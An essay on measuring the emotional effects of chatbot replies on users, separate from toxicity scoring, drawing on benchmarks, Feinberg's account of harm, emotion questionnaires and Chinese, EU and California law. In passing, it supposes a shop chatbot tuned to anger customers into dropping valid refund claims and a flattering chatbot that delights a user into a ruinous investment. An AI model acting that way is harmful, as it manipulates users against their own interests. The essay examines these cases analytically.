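# Measuring the emotional effects of AI outputs on users as a distinct harm

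## The difference between toxic text and an effect on the user

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot is a model set up to hold a conversation. Developers test chatbots for safety before and after release. Most of these tests check whether a reply contains things like threats, slurs or instructions for a crime. But a reply can also affect the person who reads it, and measuring that effect is a different task from judging the text. The reader may end up angrier or calmer than before, and may then do things they would not otherwise have done.

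Content toxicity is a property of a text, such as insult, threat or hate, that a judge can assess without observing any reader. An emotional effect is the difference between how a user feels after an output and how that user would have felt in a stated comparison condition, such as receiving a polite reply, using another model, or not using a chatbot at all.

### How a content test works

The tester sends the model a prompt. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) or a human rater then judges the model's output against a written definition, and the tester adds up the judgements to get a score.

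For much of the past decade, the classifier was often Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A researcher submits a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

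Jigsaw defined toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive people out of a discussion. This definition depends partly on how readers react, but the classifier receives only the comment's text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can repel one reader and draw in another, so the definition treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

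A newer and fuller example is a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, from the nonprofit MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The official run uses 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Several language models together judge whether each reply violates the rules. The score is the percentage that do, and the grade depends mostly on how that percentage compares with a reference system's. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies and the new model in 5%, the ratio is 2.5, which earns a "Fair". A ratio of 3 or more earns a "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference's rate.

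Nobody in this procedure asks how a user felt. The human raters whose labels helped to tune the jury also read the replies, but they are instructed to put personal views aside and apply the policy, and the insults they read were not aimed at them. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the harm itself, and state that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm. Version 1.0 also evaluates one prompt and one reply at a time, so it does not measure anger that builds over ten replies, though researchers have proposed longer tests.

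Many complaints about content tests are about wrong scores. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, its classifier scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 unchanged prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic. A better classifier could fix mistakes like these, but even a perfect one would not measure the user's state, because it scores only the text.

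There is a reasonable case for testing only the text and not its effect on the reader. Content tests are fast and inexpensive (Perspective returned a result in about a tenth of a second), anyone can repeat them if the classifier stays fixed, and they don't require insulting anyone. They also measure what the model writes, which a developer can change. A user's reaction depends partly on how their day is going, which the developer has little control over.

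Perhaps for these reasons, tests have assessed only text even when their subject is emotional. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of "emotional reliance", an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A grading model checks whether the output breaks OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, but no one checks whether any user became attached. OpenAI used the same kind of test for a much later model, *GPT-6 Astra*. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow. An academic paper, *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), argues that evaluation has to consider users' wellbeing as well as outputs. In its own experiment, however, a language model, Claude, wrote and judged thirty conversations, and no users took part.

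### The review of 144 datasets

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research has largely overlooked emotional harm. Part of its evidence is a review of 144 open safety datasets. It reports that the vast majority deal with content that is dangerous, toxic, biased or a breach of privacy, and that few touch on emotional harms.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 text datasets published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024 and sorts them by purpose: 53 cover broad safety, 33 social bias, 25 a single narrow safety topic, 23 the model's values and 10 "other" purposes. No category is dedicated to emotional harm, though a broad safety dataset could easily contain prompts from people in distress. The review reports no count of such prompts and no finding about emotional harm. It stresses gaps in languages other than English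 (113 of the datasets are in English only) and in realistic use.

So the "little coverage" is Ifländer and colleagues' own reading of the list, and a plausible one. The nearest entries in the catalogue include tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a 2019 collection of empathetic dialogues for training. Both are about how the model behaves. Röttger and colleagues also remark that the growing attention to deliberate attacks on models misses the risks to vulnerable people who chat without any bad intent. Still, this is an impression from a two-year-old catalogue, not a measurement.

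More datasets might not help much anyway. A safety dataset is typically a list of prompts, and even with ten thousand more about grief and rage, the people running them would still be scoring replies rather than measuring the effect on users.

### A customer and a returns chatbot

An invented example shows what would have to be measured instead of toxic text. A customer wants to return a pair of headphones that cost 90 dollars and broke after five weeks. The shop's chatbot replies that the return period ended after 30 days, that the customer should have read the terms, and that it has already explained this. The customer argues with it for ten minutes, closes the window, furious, and then either drives home or trades shares on an app.

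Psychologists use *affect* as the general word for feeling states. An *emotion* is brief and has an object, as when a customer is angry at a chatbot about a refund. A *mood* is longer and vaguer, like irritability that may last the rest of the evening. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how stirred up the person is. Anger and sadness both have negative valence, but anger usually comes with high arousal and sadness with low. If a survey's only question is "How good or bad do you feel?", researchers can't distinguish a furious customer from a dejected one, which matters if they are concerned about what furious people do next.

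It also matters whether the feeling comes from the thing being decided. If the customer is deciding whether to buy from this shop again, the anger is an *integral* emotion and may even be useful information. If the anger carries over to an unrelated decision, such as whether to overtake a lorry, it is an *incidental* emotion.

Suppose the customer rates their anger at 70 out of 100 after the argument. They were already angry about the broken headphones before the chat, so measuring the chatbot's emotional effect requires a comparison condition. If a polite chatbot that refused the same refund would have left them at 55, the effect of the rudeness is 15 points. If a polite chatbot that granted the refund would have left them at 20, the effect is 50 points, but that figure combines the tone of the reply with the loss of 90 dollars. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things,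 so an effect is only meaningful when the comparison is stated.

No one can observe the same customer in both conditions at the same moment. The usual solution is *random assignment*, in which a coin toss decides which chatbot each of several hundred customers gets. This spreads differences in mood and temperament about evenly over the two groups, so the gap between their average ratings afterwards estimates the average effect. An average effect of 15 points could mean that every customer became 15 points angrier, or that a quarter became 60 points angrier and the rest were unaffected.

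Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the gap into an *effect size*, written d, by dividing the difference between the two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean. With a standard deviation of 30 points,

d = (70 − 55) / 30 = 0.5.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random customer from the rude group would be angrier than a random customer from the polite group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups overlap heavily even when the effect is real.

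### Where toxicity and effect come apart

Suppose first that the chatbot writes that only an idiot would lose a receipt, and the user is hurt. A toxicity classifier would very probably flag the line, so its result would match the effect on the user. AILuminate's rules would allow the line, though, because they forbid demeaning people only on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics, and carelessness with receipts is not one.

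The same line could make the user laugh if a horrible shopkeeper said it in a comic story the user had asked for. Perspective would still report as much toxicity as before, because its score for the same words doesn't change with where they occur. AILuminate would pass the line because it makes an exception for what characters say in narratives, and this time the reason fits the user's experience.

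The polite refusal is a hard case for content tests. "I'm sorry, but I can't accept returns after 30 days. Is there anything else I can help you with?" contains nothing rude, but it might well enrage someone reading it for the fourth time. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse legitimate requests, which gets closer to the source of this frustration than a toxicity score does. But a test for needless refusals wouldn't flag this reply, because it correctly applies the shop's policy.

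The last case is a harmless answer, such as a chatbot telling a customer that the shop opens at nine o'clock. The text has low toxicity and no effect on the customer. Any method for measuring emotional effects has to show no effect here. If it detects anger, it is probably picking up anger that people brought with them.

These cases show that toxic text and an upset reader can each occur without the other, but not how often. If most of the anger that chatbots cause follows open insults, and few people request insults for fun, then a toxicity score would be an adequate and very easy substitute for measuring the emotional effect. Whether those conditions hold is an empirical question that more invented cases can't settle.

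### Four claims

Someone who says that the returns chatbot did harm, and that current testing would not have caught it, is making four claims:

1. The output changed the feeling: the customer is angrier than they would have been in the comparison condition.
2. The feeling changed the behaviour: because of that anger, the customer drove or traded more riskily.
3. The result is a harm.
4. Content tests miss it.

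The two claims need separate evidence. The first fails if the broken headphones and the lost money alone caused the anger. The second can fail even when the first holds, because the customer may always drive fast, or may have hurried because the argument made them late. In the latter case, the chatbot did change the driving, but not through anger. Participants in a workshop on chatbot harms made a related point when they asked for a distinction between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that lead to them, according to the summary in Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*.

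The third claim is independent of the second. A customer who drives home carefully may still have spent the evening in a rage. Ifländer and colleagues would count that as an affective harm if it sets back the person's psychological wellbeing, though others will call it an ordinary nuisance. Riskier trades also sometimes make money, so showing that anger led someone to take more risk doesn't show that it led to a loss.

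The fourth claim depends on what the chatbot wrote. A toxicity classifier would probably catch "idiot" and probably miss "you should have read the terms". This makes it hard to test all four claims with one experiment. Open insults seem the surest way to make participants angry, which helps with the first claim, but they are also the outputs that existing tests are most likely to flag.

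## When a change in feeling is a harm in its own right

Suppose the returns chatbot did make the customer angrier, but the customer then drove home carefully, made no trades and was calm by bedtime. Philosophers have several accounts of harm, and whether this customer was harmed depends on which account we use.

### Being worse off than otherwise

On the simplest account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. This is the same comparison that defines an emotional effect, with the added judgement that the difference is bad for the person. Most people find 15 extra points of anger unpleasant, so the rude reply harmed the customer slightly.

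Comparing the customer's mood before and after the chat is easier because the earlier mood can be observed, but it can hide the harm a rude refusal does. Suppose the customer started the chat at 80 points of anger and left at 70, when a polite refusal would have let them cool to 55. They left calmer than they arrived, but the rudeness still left them 15 points angrier than they would otherwise have been.

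This account has a well-known problem. If the chatbot had been offline, the customer might have phoned a clerk who was just as rude. In that case the chatbot left the customer no worse off than they would have been, so on this account it did no harm. Yet an insult seems to hurt just as much even if someone else would have delivered it. Some philosophers respond by dropping the comparison and saying that someone does harm whenever they cause another person to be in a bad state. This counts the insult as a harm, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two chatbots, because the developer needs to know which one leaves people angrier.

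If we judge harm by comparing an output with an alternative, the choice of alternative can determine whether the output counts as harmful or beneficial. Tappin illustrates this in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* with a loneliness experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3 or an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and didn't fall in the other two. So the chatbot helped compared with YouTube but made no clear difference compared with a stranger. It might have done harm compared with an evening among friends, but the study didn't include that condition.

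Tappin's other examples include a four-week trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, in people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Their symptoms improved relative to a control group on a waiting list. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may make people worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

The effect on the returns customer also depends on the comparison. The rude chatbot added 15 points of anger compared with a polite refusal. But if the real alternative was forty minutes on hold, which would have left the customer at 85, the same rude chat left them 15 points less angry. Both results are correct. Tappin thinks no comparison is inherently right, but that anyone asking what chatbots do to society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. A developer choosing the chatbot's tone needs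 to compare the rude version with the polite one.

The real alternative can also change. Tappin points out that once everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. Similarly, if shops all close their phone lines, the alternative to a nasty chatbot will be no help at all, and the chatbot will look good by comparison.

### Feinberg's line between harm and offence

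Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* gives a more demanding account from legal philosophy, in which a harm is the invasion of an interest. You have an interest in something when you have a stake in it, meaning that you gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Some interests are in things almost everyone needs, like health and enough money. Others come from long-range goals, such as writing a book or raising a family. Merely wanting something doesn't give you an interest in it. Football fans may badly want their team to win, but few have a stake in the result unless they have bet on the match.

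The customer has a stake in their 90 dollars, but their anger isn't necessarily a harm. Feinberg thinks people are "commonly enough disappointed, dissatisfied, even frustrated without suffering harm". He distinguishes *fulfilling* a want, which means that the wanted thing happens, from *satisfying* it, which is the pleasant feeling that usually follows. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the shop has already approved the refund but the chatbot wrongly reports a refusal. The customer is furious, though nothing has blocked the refund. A stoic customer might lose the 90 dollars and feel nothing. Feinberg ties harm to whether the want is fulfilled, so the stoic suffers a small harm and the furious customer doesn't.

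Feinberg later put these feelings in their own category. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reproduces a passage that divides "unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences" into those that hurt and those that offend. The offended states include irritation, frustration, "certain kinds of responsive anger," disgust, embarrassment and boredom. An irritated user is therefore close to the standard example of someone who has not necessarily been harmed.

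"Not necessarily" still allows for exceptions, though. In the earlier essay, Feinberg mentions that harm to a child can also damage the parent's own interests, partly by straining the parent's emotional stability. So people can have an interest in their emotional stability, and anger that wrecked it for months would count as a harm. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* similarly distinguishes severe feelings that impair a person's liberty, such as those caused by harassment or emotional abuse, from mere resentment or dislike. One bad evening after a chat about headphones seems to belong with the milder feelings.

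Something classed as an offence can still be important. Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988) discusses an "offense principle", which holds that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal ban. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense* lists conditions that narrow the principle, including that the behaviour must violate someone's rights. A gratuitous insult might meet that condition, but a polite refusal under the shop's published terms wouldn't.

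Feinberg was working out what the state may forbid, and a high threshold for harm makes sense when the penalty could be prison. A company deciding how its chatbot should phrase a refusal imposes no such penalty, so it can reasonably care about feelings that fall well short of that threshold. Much of the disagreement over whether irritation is "really" a harm may come from people having different decisions in mind.

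### Lost welfare and lost autonomy

A classical utilitarian, for whom welfare consists in the quality of experience, would readily count the irritated customer as harmed, because the evening was less pleasant than it would have been. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, warns against tests so strict that they exclude minor harms. A harm can be too minor to be worth worrying about. That seems to describe the customer's evening better than "no harm" does, since any cutoff for how many minutes of anger count as harm would be arbitrary.

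Concern for autonomy raises a different question, whether the chatbot bypassed the user's own judgement. In Feinberg's essay, any interference with a voluntary action invades an interest in liberty. Where that harm looks too trivial to matter, Feinberg suggests that a liberal might fall back on the further principle that infringing someone's autonomy is seriously wrong even when it does them at most trivial harm.

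Suppose a questionnaire shows that two shops' chatbots each raise customers' anger by 15 points. The first shop's chatbot is badly written. The second shop found that angry customers abandon valid claims, so it tuned its chatbot to anger them. The anger reduces both groups' welfare equally, but only the second shop is manipulating its customers' choices, and the questionnaire would not detect that difference.

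### The definition of affective harm

Ifländer and colleagues define affective harm in terms of both welfare and autonomy. Under their definition, an AI system's effect on how a person feels or functions emotionally is a harm if it lowers their psychological wellbeing, reduces their emotional autonomy, makes it harder for them to manage their own feelings, or affects their "ability to act in the world as themselves". The effect counts as a harm "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual".

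The definition has no threshold. Whether the returns customer qualifies depends on whether psychological wellbeing includes how someone feels this evening or only something steadier, like mental health.

Ifländer and colleagues sort affective harms by duration. A single-turn harm comes from one wrongful output that sets off extreme emotion or a crisis. A multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure to outputs that may each look acceptable. Their example is a recommender system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. A long-term harm changes a person's emotional outlook, such as what they expect of other people, possibly without the person noticing.

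They also sort harms by who bears them, which may be:

- the individual user, who may come to depend on a companion chatbot;
- a demographic group, as when models attribute passive emotions to women and aggressive ones to men in identical scenarios;
- a third party who never used the system, such as the friend of a user who has become less willing to make up after a quarrel;
- society as a whole, for example through content that spreads rage across a population.

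An irritated user doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Most irritation is too mild to count as "extreme" emotion. Ten maddening replies in a row would be multi-turn, but the multi-turn examples are mostly about self-harm, dependence and flattery. Anger appears mainly as outrage and polarisation in whole populations. The definition may include everyday anger, but Ifländer and colleagues had other harms in mind. Their paper is also conceptual and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that some of the harms lack empirical support.

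Their contrast with *engagement harm* is more useful here. Research on engagement studies how a system affects behaviour, such as by holding attention and lengthening sessions, while affective safety concerns how it affects the person's emotional life. The same design can cause both problems, but either can occur alone. The returns customer left in a rage after ten minutes with the chatbot, which is too short to count as overuse. Someone else may lose four hours to a word game with a chatbot and feel fine throughout.

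Ifländer and colleagues also claim that affective harm lies in the person's emotional life, not in their behaviour. If so, risky driving after the chat isn't part of the affective harm, though it may be a further harm that the anger causes. Their definition doesn't quite fit this claim, because it includes "ability to act in the world", which is partly about behaviour.

### Harm that the user does not recognise

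The clause about unrecognised harm covers several situations. A user may be angry because of the chatbot's tone but blame their headphones. Another may be tense without noticing it. A third may know exactly how the chatbot has changed their feelings and be glad of it.

The easy case is a user who knows they are angry but blames the wrong cause. Random assignment can reveal the chatbot's average effect even if every participant misidentifies what annoyed them. The clause also raises no problem here on almost any account of harm. According to Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a classical utilitarian denies that an unfulfilled desire harms someone who never becomes aware of it. That objection doesn't apply here because the user is aware of being angry.

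Feinberg accepts that people can be harmed without knowing it. If someone spreads a libel about you among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, it harms you even if you never find out, because you have a stake in your reputation. This example helps less with unnoticed tension, because a reputation exists in other people's minds, whereas it is hard to say what is left of an unpleasant feeling that nobody feels. The tension might make the user lose sleep or snap at someone, but then the evidence is the lost sleep or the quarrel, which a researcher could measure.

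Ifländer and colleagues care most about the hard case, a user who is content. They describe *affective self-alienation*, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of the person's own history, but still feel authentic. For example, someone who used to enjoy a loud group of friends might find them tiresome after a year with an endlessly patient companion chatbot, and report being happier than before.

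In his essay, Feinberg makes a related argument about bad character. He imagines a cold, vain, greedy person who is doing very well, and denies that becoming warm and generous would be in that person's interest, however desirable it might be. Corrupting a person harms them only if they already had a stake in being good. By the same reasoning, the change the chatbot caused in the companion user was a harm only if they had cared about staying close to their friends.

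Researchers could test the clause by asking people at the start what they want their emotional lives to be like and comparing the answers with how things turn out. This test would work badly for children, whose wants are still forming. Feinberg even concludes that corrupting an unformed child does not directly harm the child, provided the child can still pursue its own interests effectively, though it may harm the parents. Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to doubt the account.

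Without some standard of this kind, nothing could count against a claim of hidden harm, because a user's contentment would be taken as evidence for it just as a complaint would. Such claims also raise a political worry. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's view that where the interests of others are not directly involved, a person alone must decide what to do with their life, "for better or worse". Ifländer and colleagues are right that what users report at the time can't settle the matter alone. Other evidence is therefore needed, but they write that the necessary benchmarks and metrics don't exist yet.

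### Three meanings of "distinct"

Ifländer and colleagues call affective safety a "structurally distinct" class of concerns. When the concern is a user's anger, "distinct" could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the harm can't be seen in the text, that the anger is bad even if no risky act follows, or that it needs its own remedy.

The best argument that the harm is invisible in the text is that it can accumulate, as when a polite refusal enrages a customer only after several repeats. But this shows only that testing single replies misses the effect. A classifier with the whole transcript could count the refusals, and the customer's own messages would probably show the anger. A transcript can't show how angry the same customer would have been with a different chatbot, though a good enough model might predict that. Ifländer and colleagues also accept that existing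 safety frameworks mostly cover single-turn harms. The harm is therefore often invisible in a single reply, but it is still unclear how much of it is invisible in a whole conversation.

Anger may be bad even if it leads to no risky act. If every angry customer had to stay away from cars and trading apps until they calmed down, their anger couldn't lead to risky driving or trading, but it would still spoil their evenings. Most people would pay something to avoid a spoiled evening, which is some reason to think it bad in itself. One objection combines Feinberg's point that irritation needn't be a harm with the thought that anger is sometimes fitting. If the shop is cheating its customers, anger may be what gets them to complain, and calming them down wouldn't help them. This is a good reason to deny that anger is always bad on balance, but it doesn't show that the anger has no downside for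 the customer.

The argument for giving affective harm its own remedy is that the usual remedies don't act on feelings. Ifländer and colleagues note that most of the rules they review require a notice telling users they are talking to a machine, and they doubt that a fact can correct an emotional state. A content filter wouldn't help either if the reply contains nothing to filter. But a shop could address ordinary irritation with a clearer returns policy or a button that reaches a human, without any theory of affective harm.

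A remedy aimed directly at the feeling could also backfire. Ifländer and colleagues explain that human raters reward warmth, validation and agreement, and that models learn to supply them. Training a model to avoid angering anyone would push it further in that direction. Of the three meanings, this is the weakest for everyday anger. It is more plausible for attachment to companion chatbots, where what makes the product appealing also makes it dangerous.

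### Hard cases

A user asks a chatbot whether the deadline for a visa application has passed, and it answers truthfully that it passed yesterday. The answer upsets them for the rest of the week, but it was missing the deadline that set back their interests. A comforting lie would make them feel better tonight and probably leave them worse off by next month, so an evaluation that scored the distress as harm would reward lying. To find out whether the chatbot did anything wrong, a tester would have to keep the news the same and vary only how the chatbot delivers it.

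Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help reading an ex-partner's private messages and gets angry when it refuses. A utilitarian would count the anger as a small harm to the user and record a larger benefit to the ex-partner. The refusal was still right. Measuring users' feelings can therefore help establish whether an output harmed them, but not whether the chatbot should have written something else.

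Suppose a user shares a business plan, and the chatbot points out that the business would lose money on every sale. The user feels hurt for a day but keeps their savings. Five minutes after the chat, they are worse off than if the chatbot had praised the plan, but a year later they are much better off. Researchers therefore can't use a single rating taken right after the chat to distinguish useful criticism from pointless cruelty.

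Suppose a needless pop-up irritates ten million users for 30 seconds each. That adds up to about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, of irritation. If irritation isn't a harm, the total harm is zero however many users there are. If it is a harm and tiny harms add up, the total is large, which raises an old puzzle. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* starts from a case that unsettles some consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. In it, a vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. If headaches simply add up, enough of them would outweigh the life. A developer doesn't need to solve this puzzle to deal with the pop-up, since removing it would take a few hours of an engineer's time, not someone's life. Ifländer and colleagues' category of harm to society doesn't cover the pop-up, because they regard harms to society as different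 in kind from a sum of individual harms.

A chatbot's answer can make a user feel good and still leave them worse off. A user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot calls the idea inspired, the user is delighted, and the restaurant fails within a year. Any questionnaire given that day would have shown an improvement. On Feinberg's account, this user was clearly harmed, because they lost money they needed, while the furious headphone customer may not have been harmed at all. Ifländer and colleagues treat such flattery as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. Experiments on flattering chatbots raise the comparison problem again. Tappin notes that in one of them, the researchers had told the unflattering chatbot to regard the user as in the wrong.

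### What three laws count as harm

China has gone furthest in writing emotional harm into law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the late December 2025 draft of China's Interim Measures as moving well beyond the country's earlier focus on content controls, towards addiction and other psychological harms. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

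Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes an English translation of the Measures. Article 8 prohibits "verbal violence" that harms users' dignity and mental health, content that may generate "extreme emotions" in minors, and catering to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships are damaged. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions and so harms their lawful rights and interests. The ban on verbal violence applies whether or not the user later does anything, so the Measures treat at least some psychological harm as bad in itself.

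Article 13, by contrast, requires a provider that discovers a user in a state of extreme emotion to promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. The duty applies whatever caused the emotion, so the provider must detect the feeling but doesn't have to work out whether the chatbot produced it. Detection may still be difficult. In a Chinese legal analysis, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the Measures' core concepts need better definitions.

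The Measures would almost certainly not apply to the returns chatbot. They cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as companionship, and Article 2 excludes services that don't, such as customer service and work assistants. The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the top fine as 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars), for violations that endanger life and health and have harmful consequences.

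Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Psychological harm can qualify, since Recital 29 mentions serious effects on psychological health alongside physical health and financial interests. But the ban requires a distorted decision, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that upsets someone, however badly, without changing any decision they make.

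The words "would not have otherwise taken" require a court to compare the person's decision with the one they would have made under some alternative. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that says whether that alternative should be no AI at all, another version of the same system, or whatever other source the person might have consulted. The choice could affect whether a company is fined, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

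California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, focuses on the most serious outcomes. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Like the Chinese Measures, the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares China's draft with the laws of California and New York and concludes that the American approach lets users decide what form these relationships take, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The California law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but not for measuring anger or any milder feeling.

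## How a user's emotional state is measured

A tester can't observe a user's anger directly, so they have to ask the user, record their physical responses or facial expressions, or infer the feeling from what the user types. These methods often give different results, so the choice of method can determine whether the returns chatbot appears to have made anyone angry.

### Questionnaires

The standard questionnaire is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, a list of 20 words for feelings. People rate each word from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and the ratings for the ten negative words add up to a score between 10 and 50. Students average about 14.8, with a standard deviation of 5.4, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*.

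The ten negative words do not include "angry" or "sad". Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016), in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*, explain that the designers wanted the positive and negative scores to be statistically independent and discarded words that interfered with this. The positive words include "alert", "active" and "attentive", which can also describe a furious person, and in some experiments the positive score has risen when people got angry.

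The bigger problem is adding the negative words together. Here are invented answers from two users: User A, who has just left the returns chat, and User B, who has just read a chatbot's opinion that a rash might be serious.

| PANAS words | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable, hostile | 5, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Upset, distressed | 4, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Ashamed, guilty | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Scared, afraid | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
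| Nervous, jittery | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

Both totals are 1.7 standard deviations above the student average. But the appraisal-tendency framework, a theory that people carry an emotion's way of judging events into later decisions, predicts that anger makes people take more risk and fear makes them take less. If A became bolder and B more cautious by the same amount, a study using only the totals would find no effect of negative affect on risk-taking. Some psychologists also expect sadness to draw people towards large rewards, but a sad user might score close to average because the list has no word for sadness.

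Splitting the score helps somewhat. *An Experimental Examination of the Interaction between Mood Induction Task and Personality* divides the negative words into an "upset" group (the first three rows of the table) and an "afraid" group (the next two). User A scores 18 on "upset" and 6 on "afraid", while user B scores 10 and 14. But a user mortified at losing a receipt could also score 18 on "upset" through shame and guilt, without being angry at anyone.

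Harmon-Jones and colleagues therefore wrote separate scales for eight emotions. Their anger scale has four items, "anger", "mad", "pissed off" and "rage", each rated from 1 to 7. People answer the four very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.94 and 0.97. In one test, participants imagined themselves in short stories. A story about a housemate whose stunts had showered the narrator's car with gravel produced an average anger rating of 5.69. A story about a father's death, meant to produce sadness, still produced an average anger rating of 4.00. That rating is probably accurate, since the narrator also complains that death isn't fair. A tester interested only in anger should still ask about several emotions, because one event can make some people angry and others mostly sad.

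This scale may miss ordinary irritation. All four items are fairly strong words, and Harmon-Jones and colleagues left out "frustration", which was less closely related to the others. A mildly irritated customer could truthfully answer 1 to "rage" and 2 to "mad".

Whether irritation is weak anger or something else is also unclear. *Anger, agency, risk and action* (White, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2023) lists several competing definitions of anger, one of which ranges from "mild irritation or annoyance" to rage. The paper's own model also puts irritation and anger on one continuum. Ifländer and colleagues object to classifying frustration as anger, because the difference may matter for what a system does next. One reason to agree with them is that people can be irritated by a slow page or a humming fridge without blaming anybody, while anger usually involves blame. A tester can leave the question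 open and ask about irritation and anger separately, which adds only one or two questions. The answers will show whether the two rise together and whether they predict the same behaviour.

White and colleagues' own experiment lacked such questions. They had 39 volunteers play a version of the balloon task, in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst the balloon, and measured anger through a broader score for "negative activation". People with higher scores also took more risks, but we can't tell from the score whether they were angry or merely tense. People who pump more also burst more balloons, so the risk-taking may have caused some of the bad feeling.

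Should a chatbot test just use one question, then? It is tempting, since angry people don't want to fill in forms. But people may read a single word differently from one moment to the next, and this noise hides real relationships. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

If anger and risk-taking truly correlate at 0.30 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, a study will on average find a correlation of 0.18. Harmon-Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that two to four items is the best compromise between reliability and length.

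They also warn that a flat questionnaire score doesn't prove that emotion played no part, an inference they admit to making in an earlier paper. The warning is fair, but they go on to say that we can safely assume anyone engaged in any behavior is having emotions. A safety test can't assume this, because it has to be able to find no effect.

### What asking does to the answer

If a chatbot insults a participant and a questionnaire then asks "How angry are you?", the participant can guess what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call the resulting shift in answers a *demand effect*. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because participants who got the polite chatbot have less reason to make the same guess. Listing anger among other emotions makes the purpose less obvious.

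Asking people about their anger may also change it. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, had 112 people count backwards in sevens or thirteens. In the anger condition, an experimenter who sounded annoyed and incompetent criticised them over an intercom. In the shame condition, the experimenter gave the same criticism in a warm tone. A control group worked alone with a computer. Half of each group rated their feelings before and after the counting, while the other half answered questions about things like webcams.

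During the next task, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose 1.74 above resting level in angered people who had not rated their feelings, but only 0.35 in angered people who had. Resistance in the blood vessels fell in those who had not rated their feelings and rose in those who had. Rating feelings made no clear difference in the shame and control groups. Each group had only about 18 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Observers who watched silent videos saw no difference in behaviour between people who had rated their feelings and people who had not.

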